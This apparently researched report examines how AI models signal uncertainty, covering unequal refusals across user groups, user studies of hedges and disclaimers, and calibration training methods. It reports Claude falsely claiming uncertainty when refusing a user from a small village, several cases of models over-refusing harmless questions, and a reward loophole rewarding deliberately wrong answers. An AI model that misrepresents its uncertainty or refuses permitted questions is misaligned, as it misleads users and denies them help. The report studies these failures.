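In one refusal, Claude claimed to be unsure about a question it answered correctly for other users. It said it couldn't "provide a confident answer" because the terminology seemed outside the user's experience in a small village, and that it didn't want to mislead them by guessing. This read like an honest caveat, and the user had no way to tell that the uncertainty had nothing to do with Claude's own knowledge.

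GPT-4 and Llama 3 didn't refuse these users more often than the control, so teaching a model to express doubt doesn't inevitably lead to unequal refusals. Both models were still less accurate for these users on the questions about misconceptions. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies were exaggerated, and few people introduce themselves this way. But assistants that remember earlier conversations may already have similar information about a user.

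Newer models still treat some groups unequally, but less predictably. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 harmless English prompts about different groups of people and none in Swahili. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), Gemini refused 98% of brief German questions about Swiss referendums, but 13% when the questions came with full context. Neither result concerns gaps in knowledge, and in the first, English speakers got worse service. *Lost in Translation* (2026) found that 34 open models gave slightly worse replies to writing requests phrased in less fluent English.

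A fair rule would tie the caveat to the subject, not the person asking. A doctor in Boston who asks about the drug's effects on Nigerian patients should get the same caveat as the doctor in Ibadan. The doctor in Ibadan should get no caveat when asking for the boiling point of water. Developers can test this by asking the model the same question with different descriptions of the user and counting the caveats and refusals.

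Standard bias tests may miss the problem because they score a model's answers and skip its refusals. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) compared prompts about people of different nationalities. In one set, Llama 3.1 refused about three-quarters of the prompts, most often those about North Koreans, while two other models refused none. The seven bias measures in the study's standard procedure scored none of these refusals.

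## User studies: what people do when a model says it is unsure

A caveat about Nigerian fertility rates or the mayor of Port Ellery is useful only if the reader acts on it, such as by looking the fact up. Researchers have tested how people respond when a chatbot expresses doubt, mostly with trivia and medical questions. No published experiment seems to have tested a cutoff notice directly. *Sword and Shield* (2025) found that outdated and wrong answers reduced participants' trust in a chatbot, but it didn't compare versions with and without a notice. The evidence therefore comes from other hedges and warnings.

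### The confidence readers infer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the US to read a model's answer and explanation and estimate the chance that the answer was right. (*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in January 2025.) The researchers also calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. Readers couldn't see these probabilities. The table shows how often a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one, where chance is 50%.

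| Model | Model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 59% |

The models had a fairly good signal of which answers were wrong, but they conveyed little of it to readers. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy.

In a second experiment, explanations varied in length and began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The doubtful phrases lowered readers' confidence, as intended, but longer explanations raised it. Readers had more confidence in GPT-3.5's long explanations (a median of 115 words) than in its short ones (34), even though the long ones made them no better at telling right answers from wrong. A long explanation after "I'm not sure" may therefore undo part of the warning.

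Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings in which the phrase matched the model's confidence. In this subset, readers' estimates were closer to the truth and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This was a reanalysis of existing ratings, so nobody in the study used a model whose phrases were consistently reliable. People who used such a model might learn to take its phrases more seriously.

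Participants also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and these were no more accurate when the model's wording matched its confidence. Most participants had no expertise in the subjects. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people in the US eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them look things up. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight questions, and a fourth group had no AI. One of the three AI groups saw no hedges. For the other two, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems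 like"). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the rest.

| | No hedges | First-person | Impersonal | No AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final answer agreed with the AI's | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Final answer correct | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
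| Reported doing their own web search | 19% | 27% | 23% | 93% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced participants' agreement with the AI and increased their accuracy compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges had smaller, non-significant effects. The group without AI did best, which is unsurprising given that the AI was wrong half the time.

The two hedged groups didn't differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so the results don't show that the first person works better. When hedged and unhedged answers are compared within each group, the impersonal hedge had the larger effect, cutting agreement from 85% to 71%. The first-person hedge cut it from 80% to 73%, which wasn't significant.

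One explanation is that "I'm not sure" made people wary of the whole system, whereas "It's not clear" made them doubt mainly the answer it accompanied. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, about 44% of final answers were correct in the first-person group, compared with 33% in both the impersonal group and the group that saw no hedges. These figures come from exploratory analyses, but they matter for targeted disclosure, which is meant to make people doubt only some answers.

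Participants also inferred different causes from the two wordings. About 21% of the first-person group attributed the hedges to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often thought that the question was hard or the sources conflicted. In the Nigerian drug example, first-person wording would therefore suit the version with a gap in the model's training data, and impersonal wording would suit the version with a gap in the research.

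### What a hedge costs when the answer is right

Hedging a wrong answer helped Kim and colleagues' participants, and hedging a right one hurt them. If q is the share of hedged answers that are wrong, the overall effect of hedging those answers is:

change in accuracy = q · g − (1 − q) · l

Here g is the gain in participants' accuracy when the AI is wrong, and l is the loss when it is right. For the first-person hedge, g was 8.4 percentage points and l was 3.0. For the impersonal hedge, g was 15.2 and l was 11.7. The table applies these figures to the disclosure policies compared earlier for Claude, under which 10%, 40% or 64% of the answers with a caveat were out of date.

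| Policy | Wrong answers among those hedged | First-person | Impersonal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caveat on every answer | 10% | −1.9 points | −9.0 points |
| Poorly targeted caveats | 40% | +1.6 | −0.9 |
| Well-targeted caveats | 64% | +4.3 | +5.5 |

On these numbers, people would be worse off with a caveat on every answer than with none. This is only a rough illustration, because the overall difference in accuracy between hedged and unhedged answers wasn't significant, and people would probably respond differently to hedges if they had found them reliable or saw them on every answer.

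The exact phrase also makes a large difference. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". Kim and colleagues' participants agreed with more than 70% of the hedged answers they saw. Part of the difference between the studies is that agreement includes people who would have reached the same answer alone. The hedges in Kim and colleagues' study also came before a full answer with linked sources, which gave people reasons to believe it.

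### Why trust, checking and accuracy can diverge

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. One can change without the other. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that showed the evidence for each claim in a chatbot's answer. Its 26 participants trusted the model less but didn't rely on it significantly less. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) also describes a warning that lowered people's general trust in AI but didn't reduce the influence of specific false content.

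A disclaimer that lowers trust in every answer helps people when the model is wrong but makes them do worse when it is right. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted a chatbot more did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong.

Whether people check an answer is an imperfect measure, because they can check badly. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025) found almost no correlation (0.03) between trying to verify an answer and getting the question right, across 88 search sessions. The most common form of "verification" was a subjective judgement about whether to trust the source. People also overstate how much they check. In Kim and colleagues' raw data, participants said they had used the AI's linked sources for 64% to 72% of questions, but clicked a link for only 31% to 35%.

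The most useful measure is therefore whether people end up with the right answer, tested on both right and wrong advice.

### General disclaimers and their decline

Many chatbots display a standing warning that they can make mistakes. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested such a warning on 186 medical students. Each student diagnosed three ambiguous cases, read advice attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other diagnosis, and could then change their answer. Students switched in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it.

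The title overstates this result. The confidence interval is consistent with the warning halving the odds of a change or more than doubling them. The students also gave the advice only about half the weight that people usually give advice in such experiments, so there was little trust for the warning to reduce. Because the cases were ambiguous by design, the trial couldn't show whether ignoring ChatGPT was the better decision.

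Most people already know that generative AI makes mistakes, which is what the notice tells them. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for Google and the Ad Council, a non-profit that runs public-service campaigns. Seventy per cent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. When shown sample notices, respondents preferred instructions such as "Verify the results" to statements such as "AI can make mistakes". But they also liked reading that AI is constantly improving, which wouldn't help anyone spot an error, so their preferences don't reliably show which notices work.

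Medical disclaimers such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice" have largely disappeared from models' answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models released between 2022 and 2025 500 medical questions, three times each, and counted the disclaimers in their answers.

| Model's release year | Answers with a medical disclaimer |
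| --- | --- |
| 2022 (GPT-3.5 Turbo only) | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The study didn't count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so the newer models' answers may be less reckless than the table suggests. For questions about medical images, it reports that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't fit the study's own results. Gemini 2.0 Flash still added disclaimers to between 26% and 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image, and the average across the four 2025 models is about 10%.

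Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to the seriousness of the question. They couldn't determine why disclaimers had become less common. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn suggests that companies may be dropping them to win users' trust.

But restoring the old disclaimers wouldn't achieve much. GPT-3.5 Turbo put one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions, where an outdated fact can do serious harm. A patient who reads "I am not a doctor" also doesn't learn that a guideline may have changed.

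### Repeated warnings

*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) studied warnings in everyday use. For two weeks, 45 frequent chatbot users had a browser extension that used a second model to check every answer for problems such as overconfidence and possible made-up facts. The extension hid its findings in the first week and showed them in the second, when it flagged 44% of answers.

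All but one participant said the tool had made them more aware of possible harms. Participants rated chatbots as slightly less often correct than before, but their overall trust barely changed. They questioned a flagged answer, corrected it or asked for a source 10.8% of the time, compared with 8.7% when the flags were hidden, but the difference wasn't significant. They also reported seeking alternative viewpoints less often in the second week. Everyone went through the weeks in the same order and there was no control group, so some of these changes may have had other causes.

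People may have done no extra checking because they left it to the tool. One participant felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". This supports the worry that targeted caveats make everything else look verified. The effect may be weaker for an assistant's own caveats, because this extension displayed "No issues detected" under unflagged answers.

Research on computer security has found that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. Elangovan and colleagues showed their warnings for only about a week and didn't test for this.

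### Naming what may have changed

No study here directly compares a general disclaimer with a specific caveat, such as one that mentions Port Ellery's May election and sends the user to the town's website.

Indirect evidence favours specific caveats. Participants in Elangovan and colleagues' study valued warnings that gave them a concrete reason to question a claim, and some wanted the tool to point to the exact statement at fault. Telling people where to check should also help, because participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study could recognise doubtful answers but not correct them, while those in Kim and colleagues' study, who could search, got more questions right.

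*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a related experiment, found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. Of people who saw that disclosure, 79% remembered it, compared with 98% of those who saw a plain "AI" label, so a notice can be less memorable and still change how people respond.

A specific caveat could also backfire by making readers trust the rest of the answer more, because a model that mentions the May election sounds well informed. One respondent in *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) said a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in it. Keeping the caveat to one sentence would at least limit the effect of length.

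There is hardly any evidence on where to place a disclaimer or hedge. Todkar found no significant difference between a banner above the text and a note below it, but the study had only 52 respondents. Its measure was also weak, because people rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was none, and between 3.23 and 3.40 when there was one. Steyvers and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both found that hedges work at the start of an answer, but neither group tested another position.

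The accuracy figures from Kim and colleagues favour Anthropic's rule that Claude should mention its cutoff only when relevant, provided Claude can tell when the cutoff is relevant. But the figures come from a single session of eight questions, which is too short to show how people respond after seeing many caveats.

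## R-Tuning and calibration rewards: training a model to say what it does not know

Caveats help readers only when they appear mostly on wrong answers, so a model needs some way to tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Ordinary post-training doesn't teach this. Its example conversations almost always contain an answer, and, as Kalai and colleagues pointed out, the usual scoring gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong guess. Researchers first tried changing the examples, and more recently have tried changing the scoring.

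### Adding doubt to the examples

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, used the model's own mistakes to decide which examples should express doubt. Their method has four steps:

1. The model answers every question in a training set once.
2. The researchers compare its answers with the correct ones and sort the questions into those it got right and those it got wrong.
3. They write a training example for each question. It contains the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model got the question right and "I am unsure" if it didn't.
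4. They fine-tune the model on all the examples.

The model should then learn to express doubt about the kinds of question it tends to get wrong. Zhang and colleagues tried this on three early models and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning, which used the same questions and answers without the added sentences. They measured average precision, which is high when a model's most confident answers are the right ones. The table shows the results on subjects left out of training. ParaRel contains short factual questions, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions.

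| Model | ParaRel, ordinary | ParaRel, R-Tuning | MMLU, ordinary | MMLU, R-Tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenLLaMA, 3 billion parameters | 68.4 | 69.4 | 26.1 | 24.8 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 78.1 | 74.6 | 66.4 | 68.7 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 64.1 | 77.3 | 67.4 | 77.4 |

Only the largest model gained much, and the middle one got worse on ParaRel.

The R-Tuned models also refused 87% to 99% of questions that contradicted common sense or relied on invented concepts, compared with 1% to 35% after ordinary fine-tuning. However, a model that refused everything would do even better on such questions. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on factual questions with a version of R-Tuning and found that it then refused school maths problems too. The model solved 83.0% of these problems before the training, but afterwards it solved 2.4% and declined 91.3%. This version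 was harsher than the original, because it replaced the correct answer with "I don't know", whereas Zhang and colleagues only added an expression of doubt.

### A reward for accurate confidence

R-Tuning has only two levels of confidence, which Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to give a number. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Under their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model reasons about a question, answers it, and states how confident it is. The score is:

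reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier score of a single answer.

Suppose the model's answer has a 30% chance of being right. If it states a confidence of 0.3, it earns 0.51 when it is right and −0.09 when it is wrong, which averages out at 0.09. If it states 0.9, it earns 0.99 or −0.81, an average of −0.27. For any true chance p, the average is:

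average reward = p² − (q − p)²

The second term disappears when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right, so the expected reward is highest when the model reports its confidence honestly. The remaining term, p², grows with that chance, so the model also has a reason to give the answer most likely to be right.

Each part of the formula is needed. If the reward were only the Brier term, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Under RLCR, that answer earns 0, less than the 0.09 for an honest answer that is unlikely to be right. Damani and colleagues show that some other standard calibration measures would bring the problem back. With the logarithmic score, for example, a deliberate error would beat an honest attempt whenever the attempt had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

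They trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each come with several paragraphs of text, and tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets. In the table, the calibration gap is the expected calibration error in percentage points. "Ranking" is how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one; chance would give 50%.

| | Right | Calibration gap | Ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
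| HotpotQA, before training | 39.7% | 53 | 54% |
| HotpotQA, reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 50% |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 69% |
| Other sets, before training | 53.3% | 40 | 54% |
| Other sets, reward for correctness only | 53.9% | 46 | 50% |
| Other sets, RLCR | 56.2% | 21 | 68% |

When the model was rewarded only for correctness, its calibration gap equalled its share of wrong answers (37% on HotpotQA and 46% elsewhere), as happens when a model states close to 100% confidence in every answer. Asking this model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced the gap on HotpotQA only from 37 to 34 points.

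RLCR's gap of 3 points makes the method look better than it is. A model that got 62.1% of the questions right and stated 62.1% confidence every time would have no gap and a Brier score of 0.24. RLCR's Brier score was 0.21. Most of the improvement therefore came from the model learning how often it is right in general, which supports only a blanket disclaimer. The ranking figure of 69% matters more for targeted caveats, and it is useful but modest.

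HotpotQA also trained the model to express doubt when the supplied text was incomplete. Each question depends on two of the paragraphs, and the researchers removed one, both or neither. The model could often detect that the text was missing something, which is easier than detecting that it never learned something.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Under RLCR, the model always gives an answer, and the developer has to choose the confidence level below which to withhold it. TruthRL, by Wei and colleagues, trains the model itself to abstain. As in AA-Omniscience, a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores -1, and "I don't know" scores 0, so the model should answer only when it has more than a 50% chance of being right.

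During training, the model answers each question several times, and the program compares each answer's reward with the group average. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. If two of ten replies are right, two are abstentions and six are wrong, the average is −0.4. Abstaining scores above that, so training makes it more likely. With five right and three wrong, the average is 0.2, and training makes abstaining less likely. If abstentions also earn −1, they never score higher than a wrong answer, and the model soon stops abstaining.

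The next table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B answering from memory, averaged over four sets of factual questions, only one of which was used for training. The share of abstentions is calculated from the other two columns.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 15% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Their version of R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 47% |
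| Two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 49% |

R-Tuning and TruthRL led to about the same number of abstentions, but TruthRL kept far more of the right answers. Per 100 questions, the Llama model trained with TruthRL gave 33 fewer wrong answers and one fewer right answer than the untrained model. Qwen2.5 7B gave 49 fewer wrong answers and about four fewer right ones. These are small models answering hard questions, though. By TruthRL's own scoring, a model that always declined would get zero. The trained Llama model scored 10.5 points per 100 questions overall, but −7.7 on the hardest of the four question sets, which is worse than always declining.

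A developer can make the model more or less cautious by changing the reward for abstaining. If that reward is *a*, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above (1 + *a*)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of *a*, this time giving Llama retrieved documents to read. The last two columns show the scores when each wrong answer loses 1 or 3 points.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
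| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 31 | −23 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 37 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 35 | 3 |

Their conclusion that zero is the best reward follows from their choice of a penalty of 1. For a medical assistant, where errors do more harm, the most cautious version is best. RLCR is more flexible because one trained model can serve both a hospital and a quiz app, each with its own threshold.

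The most useful answer in the Port Ellery example was that Ana Ruiz was mayor in January 2026 and that this may have changed. Neither method directly teaches a model to answer this way. TruthRL would push the model towards "I don't know", which leaves out Ruiz's name. RLCR would keep the name and add a confidence score, but the user wouldn't learn why the score was low. To train the model to give the dated answer, a developer would need a grader that gives credit for a true statement with a date attached.

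### How a model registers an unfamiliar name

This training is easier if the model already has some internal signal that it lacks an answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a signal in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

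They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into many separate features, each active on only a few inputs. For every feature they calculated:

separation = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

Some features scored highly in all four categories. One was active on the invented player Wilson Brown and the invented Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". A feature with the opposite pattern was active on LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine".

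These features affect what the model does. When the researchers increased the "unknown" feature in the smaller Gemma model, it refused nearly every question about unfamiliar names and also refused to answer about a famous player. When they removed the feature from the model's parameters, refusals dropped sharply. Increasing the "known" feature led the model to make up facts about Wilson Brown.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in a version of Gemma that had only been pre-trained, but the same features also controlled refusals in the assistant version. Post-training had apparently connected an existing signal to the words of a refusal. That may be why fairly simple training can teach a model to abstain on questions it has never seen. The evidence is limited because the changes were about twice as strong as the model's normal activity at that point, and the effects were weaker in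 two larger models.

The model's reports about itself also don't reliably reflect this signal. Gemma still leaned towards yes when asked "Are you sure you know" followed by an unfamiliar name. Strengthening either feature moved its answer in the expected direction, but only slightly for unfamiliar names. This could help explain why models' claims about their knowledge match their actual knowledge so loosely in FinDendro, although nobody has looked for these features in the models FinDendro tested.

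An assistant might not need to state its doubt itself. In another experiment, Ferrando and colleagues looked for signs of an upcoming error just before the model began its answer. One feature, which is also active on phrases such as "remains under investigation", gave a ranking figure of 73%. A developer could use software to read such a feature and trigger a search or a caveat. Anthropic has its own reasons to read internal activity directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so the written reasoning may reveal less about what the model is doing.

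### When a familiar name switches off a refusal

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The model completed the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". But when a user asked which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it had no record of such a person.

According to their analysis, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default in a conversation, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. A question about Michael Jordan activates many of these suppressing features, so Claude answers "Basketball". Batkin's name activates none strongly enough, so Claude declines to answer. When the researchers increased the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, Claude named an apparently random sport.

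This arrangement fails when the model recognizes a name but lacks the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Karpathy's name had weakly activated some of the "known answer" features, which inhibited the refusal. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, Claude declined the Karpathy question too.

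Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that some interventions didn't work as expected. For example, increasing the "unknown name" features didn't make Claude refuse the question about Jordan.

If other models work in this way, training can build on the signal for some knowledge gaps but not for others:

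| Question | Is the name familiar? | Likely effect on the default refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is the mayor of a village of 400 people? | No | It stays in place |
| Who sings a song that came out after the cutoff? | Usually not | It stays in place |
| What is Nigeria's fertility rate? | Yes | The country's name may switch it off |
| Who is the president of a country that has just held an election? | Yes | The country's name may switch it off |

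Ferrando and colleagues have some evidence for the second row. The "unknown" features were more active than the "known" ones on 283 titles of songs released after the models' cutoffs. The last two rows are predictions, but the third would fit Claude Opus 5's poor results on African statistics. In the last row, the model did learn an answer, and nothing about the name indicates that the answer is out of date.

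### Labels and answers that go out of date

R-Tuning's labels mark the questions that one model got wrong when it was tested. A newer model will know some of those answers, and training it on the old labels would teach it to say it does not know them. The developer therefore has to repeat the test for every model.

Labels may even become outdated during a single training run. Wei and colleagues tried using labels to improve TruthRL. They had the model answer each training question 256 times, marked the question as unknown if every answer was wrong, and rewarded abstaining on those questions. The average score fell slightly, from 25.6 to 23.2. They suggest that the model's knowledge changed during training while the labels stayed the same, though they didn't test this explanation.

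RLCR and the basic version of TruthRL avoid the problem by checking each new answer during training. But they check it against a list of correct answers, which can also be out of date. If the list gives Ana Ruiz as the mayor of Port Ellery, both rewards will train the model to name Ruiz confidently. If the developer updates the list to Tom Adeyemi, the model loses a point for naming Ruiz and may learn to be less sure about small-town mayors.

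One variant of R-Tuning would miss these examples entirely. To avoid needing correct answers, Zhang and colleagues asked the model each question ten times and measured how much its answers varied:

u = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the share of the ten replies that give answer j. Ten identical answers score 0, and ten different ones score 2.3. The half of the questions with the highest scores got "I am unsure". This version worked slightly better than the original in most of the tests. But a model that names Ruiz all ten times also scores 0, so the method would train it to add "I am sure".

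Even with a current list, a developer can train only on changes that have already happened. If the pre-training text ends in May and post-training takes place in August, the developer has three months of changed facts to train on, but people may use the model for another year. The model would have to learn how fast different kinds of facts change and apply that to whatever date appears in its system prompt.

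The RLCR reward increases only a little if the assistant learns this for facts that change slowly. The table uses the same model of random change as before and assumes the assistant was certain of the fact at its cutoff six months ago.

| Fact | Chance that it still holds | Average reward for stating that chance | Average reward for stating 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office that changes hands every four years | 88% | 0.78 | 0.76 |
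| Software version that lasts three months | 14% | 0.02 | −0.73 |

RLCR squares the error, so a model that ignores the passage of time loses a lot of reward on the software version and almost none on the office. A developer who wants caveats about officeholders would probably have to reward those caveats separately or rely on a written rule like Anthropic's.

Reused conversations could also teach a model the wrong cutoff. Old ones often contain ChatGPT's former disclaimer, which may be why some newer models, such as GPT-OSS-120B, wrongly give September 2021 as their cutoff. The Stanford experiment that changed the years in OLMo2's example conversations makes this more plausible, because it showed that post-training text can determine a model's answers about time. But it tested answers about the current year, not the cutoff, and a model could also have picked up the disclaimer in pre-training.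 A direct test would be to remove every mention of the disclaimer from the training data and check whether the model's answer changed. Developers could easily search reused conversations for old cutoff dates.

### Whether trained doubt carries over

No developer can write training examples for every town and every kind of statistic, so the training has to carry over to questions it didn't include. The results so far suggest that training with rewards carries over better than training with fixed labels. The R-Tuned model refused nearly all of the maths problems, whereas the TruthRL model, trained on factual questions, declined only 2.7% and solved 84.6%, slightly more than before training.

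RLCR's improvement in calibration carried over only partly to other kinds of questions. After training on HotpotQA, the model's calibration gap on other question sets was 21 points, about half what it had been but seven times the gap on HotpotQA itself. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error often remains high, and that the model may give high confidence to answers that contradict each other. They also trained on maths and tested on five other question sets, including trivia. The gap fell from 45 to 25 points, but the ranking figure rose only from 53% to 60%. The model had become less overconfident overall, but not much better at distinguishing which of its answers were likely to be wrong.

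In one version, they first fine-tuned the model on 500 written examples of how to analyse uncertainty. This improved calibration further but lowered accuracy on the non-maths questions from about 51% to 44%, possibly because the model forgot some of what it knew.

None of these experiments tests whether a model trained to express doubt also does so about facts that have changed since its cutoff, or about countries and groups with little training text. The internal features suggest that this training would carry over better to obscure names than to missing facts about well-known places. Kadavath and colleagues' trained estimates carried over poorly from trivia to other tasks, which is another reason for caution.

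Lindsey writes that alignment training frequently fails to generalise, and that Anthropic's attempts to shape Claude's character tend to change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. That concerns character more than knowledge, but training a model to add caveats could easily have equally narrow effects. A model trained on questions such as "Who is the current chancellor?" might learn to add a caveat when it sees the word "current" and still give an outdated limit for lead in blood without one.

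More encouragingly, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods against ten problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't trained for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents measured their progress on public benchmarks, so a similar search for better disclosure would need benchmarks that test whether models disclose gaps in their knowledge.

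A developer could train a model to express doubt using only trivia questions, then test it on questions about revised medical guidelines and African countries, some of which could come from TempoMed-Bench and NaijaFacts. The developer would count the caveats on right answers as well as wrong ones.

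## Disclosure by developers: the EU template and California's training-data law

Somebody has to know when a model's data end and what they cover, whether a caveat comes from training or from a written rule. Developers have records of this, but outsiders can only estimate it by testing the model. Many developers publish a cutoff date, and laws in the EU and California now require them to describe the data as well.

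### Published cutoffs and model cards

Model documentation goes back to two proposals AI researchers made in 2018, datasheets and model cards. A datasheet records a dataset's origins and what or whom it covers. A model card describes a trained model, including its intended uses and how well it works for different groups of people. Google still publishes a card for each Gemini model, but for training data, the Gemini 3.8 Flash card only refers readers to the Gemini 3.7 Flash card.

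Cutoff dates are easier to find. Temso, a company that tracks how brands appear in chatbots' answers, has collected them from developers' documentation. They include OpenAI's dates of 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra and 1 June 2026 for GPT-6.1 Terra. On a help page, OpenAI refers developers to its list of cutoffs and recommends web or file search for newer facts. Temso found no published cutoff for Google's two Gemini 4 models, Mistral Large 4 or anything from DeepSeek.

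Anthropic gives one date for the end of a model's reliable knowledge and another for the end of its training data. Among the twelve Claude models in Temso's table, the two dates differ only for the three oldest. The table below compares these dates with the single date on Anthropic's public help page in May 2026, where Anthropic wrote that each model "was trained on data up until" a certain month.

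| Model | Reliable knowledge ends | Training data end | Date on the help page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May 2025 | August 2025 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | January 2026 | August 2025 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | July 2025 | July 2025 |

If Temso copied the dates correctly, the help page gave the reliable date for Sonnet 4.6 and the end of the training data for the other two. A user would have thought that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 had equally recent knowledge, though Sonnet's training data ended five months later.

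The two dates are identical for the nine newer models, so they don't show whether a model's knowledge declines before its cutoff. Li and colleagues found such a decline in Haiku 5.5, whose accuracy on financial facts began to fall eight months before its published cutoff.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the model's card, gives a cutoff of March 2026 but adds that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025, as in the rest of the Gemini 3 family. This is more candid than a single date. But Google doesn't name the domains, so a company that builds a tax assistant on the model can't tell whether the model has learned the tax law from the 14 months between those dates.

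Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card has the same caveat. A July 2026 copy of the *Gemini 3.6 Flash* card gave only the March 2026 date. Temso reports that this card now has the caveat too, so Google apparently added it later.

### The EU template

The EU's AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of the content used to train any general-purpose AI model they place on the EU market, including free and open-source models. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can do many kinds of tasks. If a company modifies another company's model enough to become legally responsible for the result, it has to describe only the data it added.

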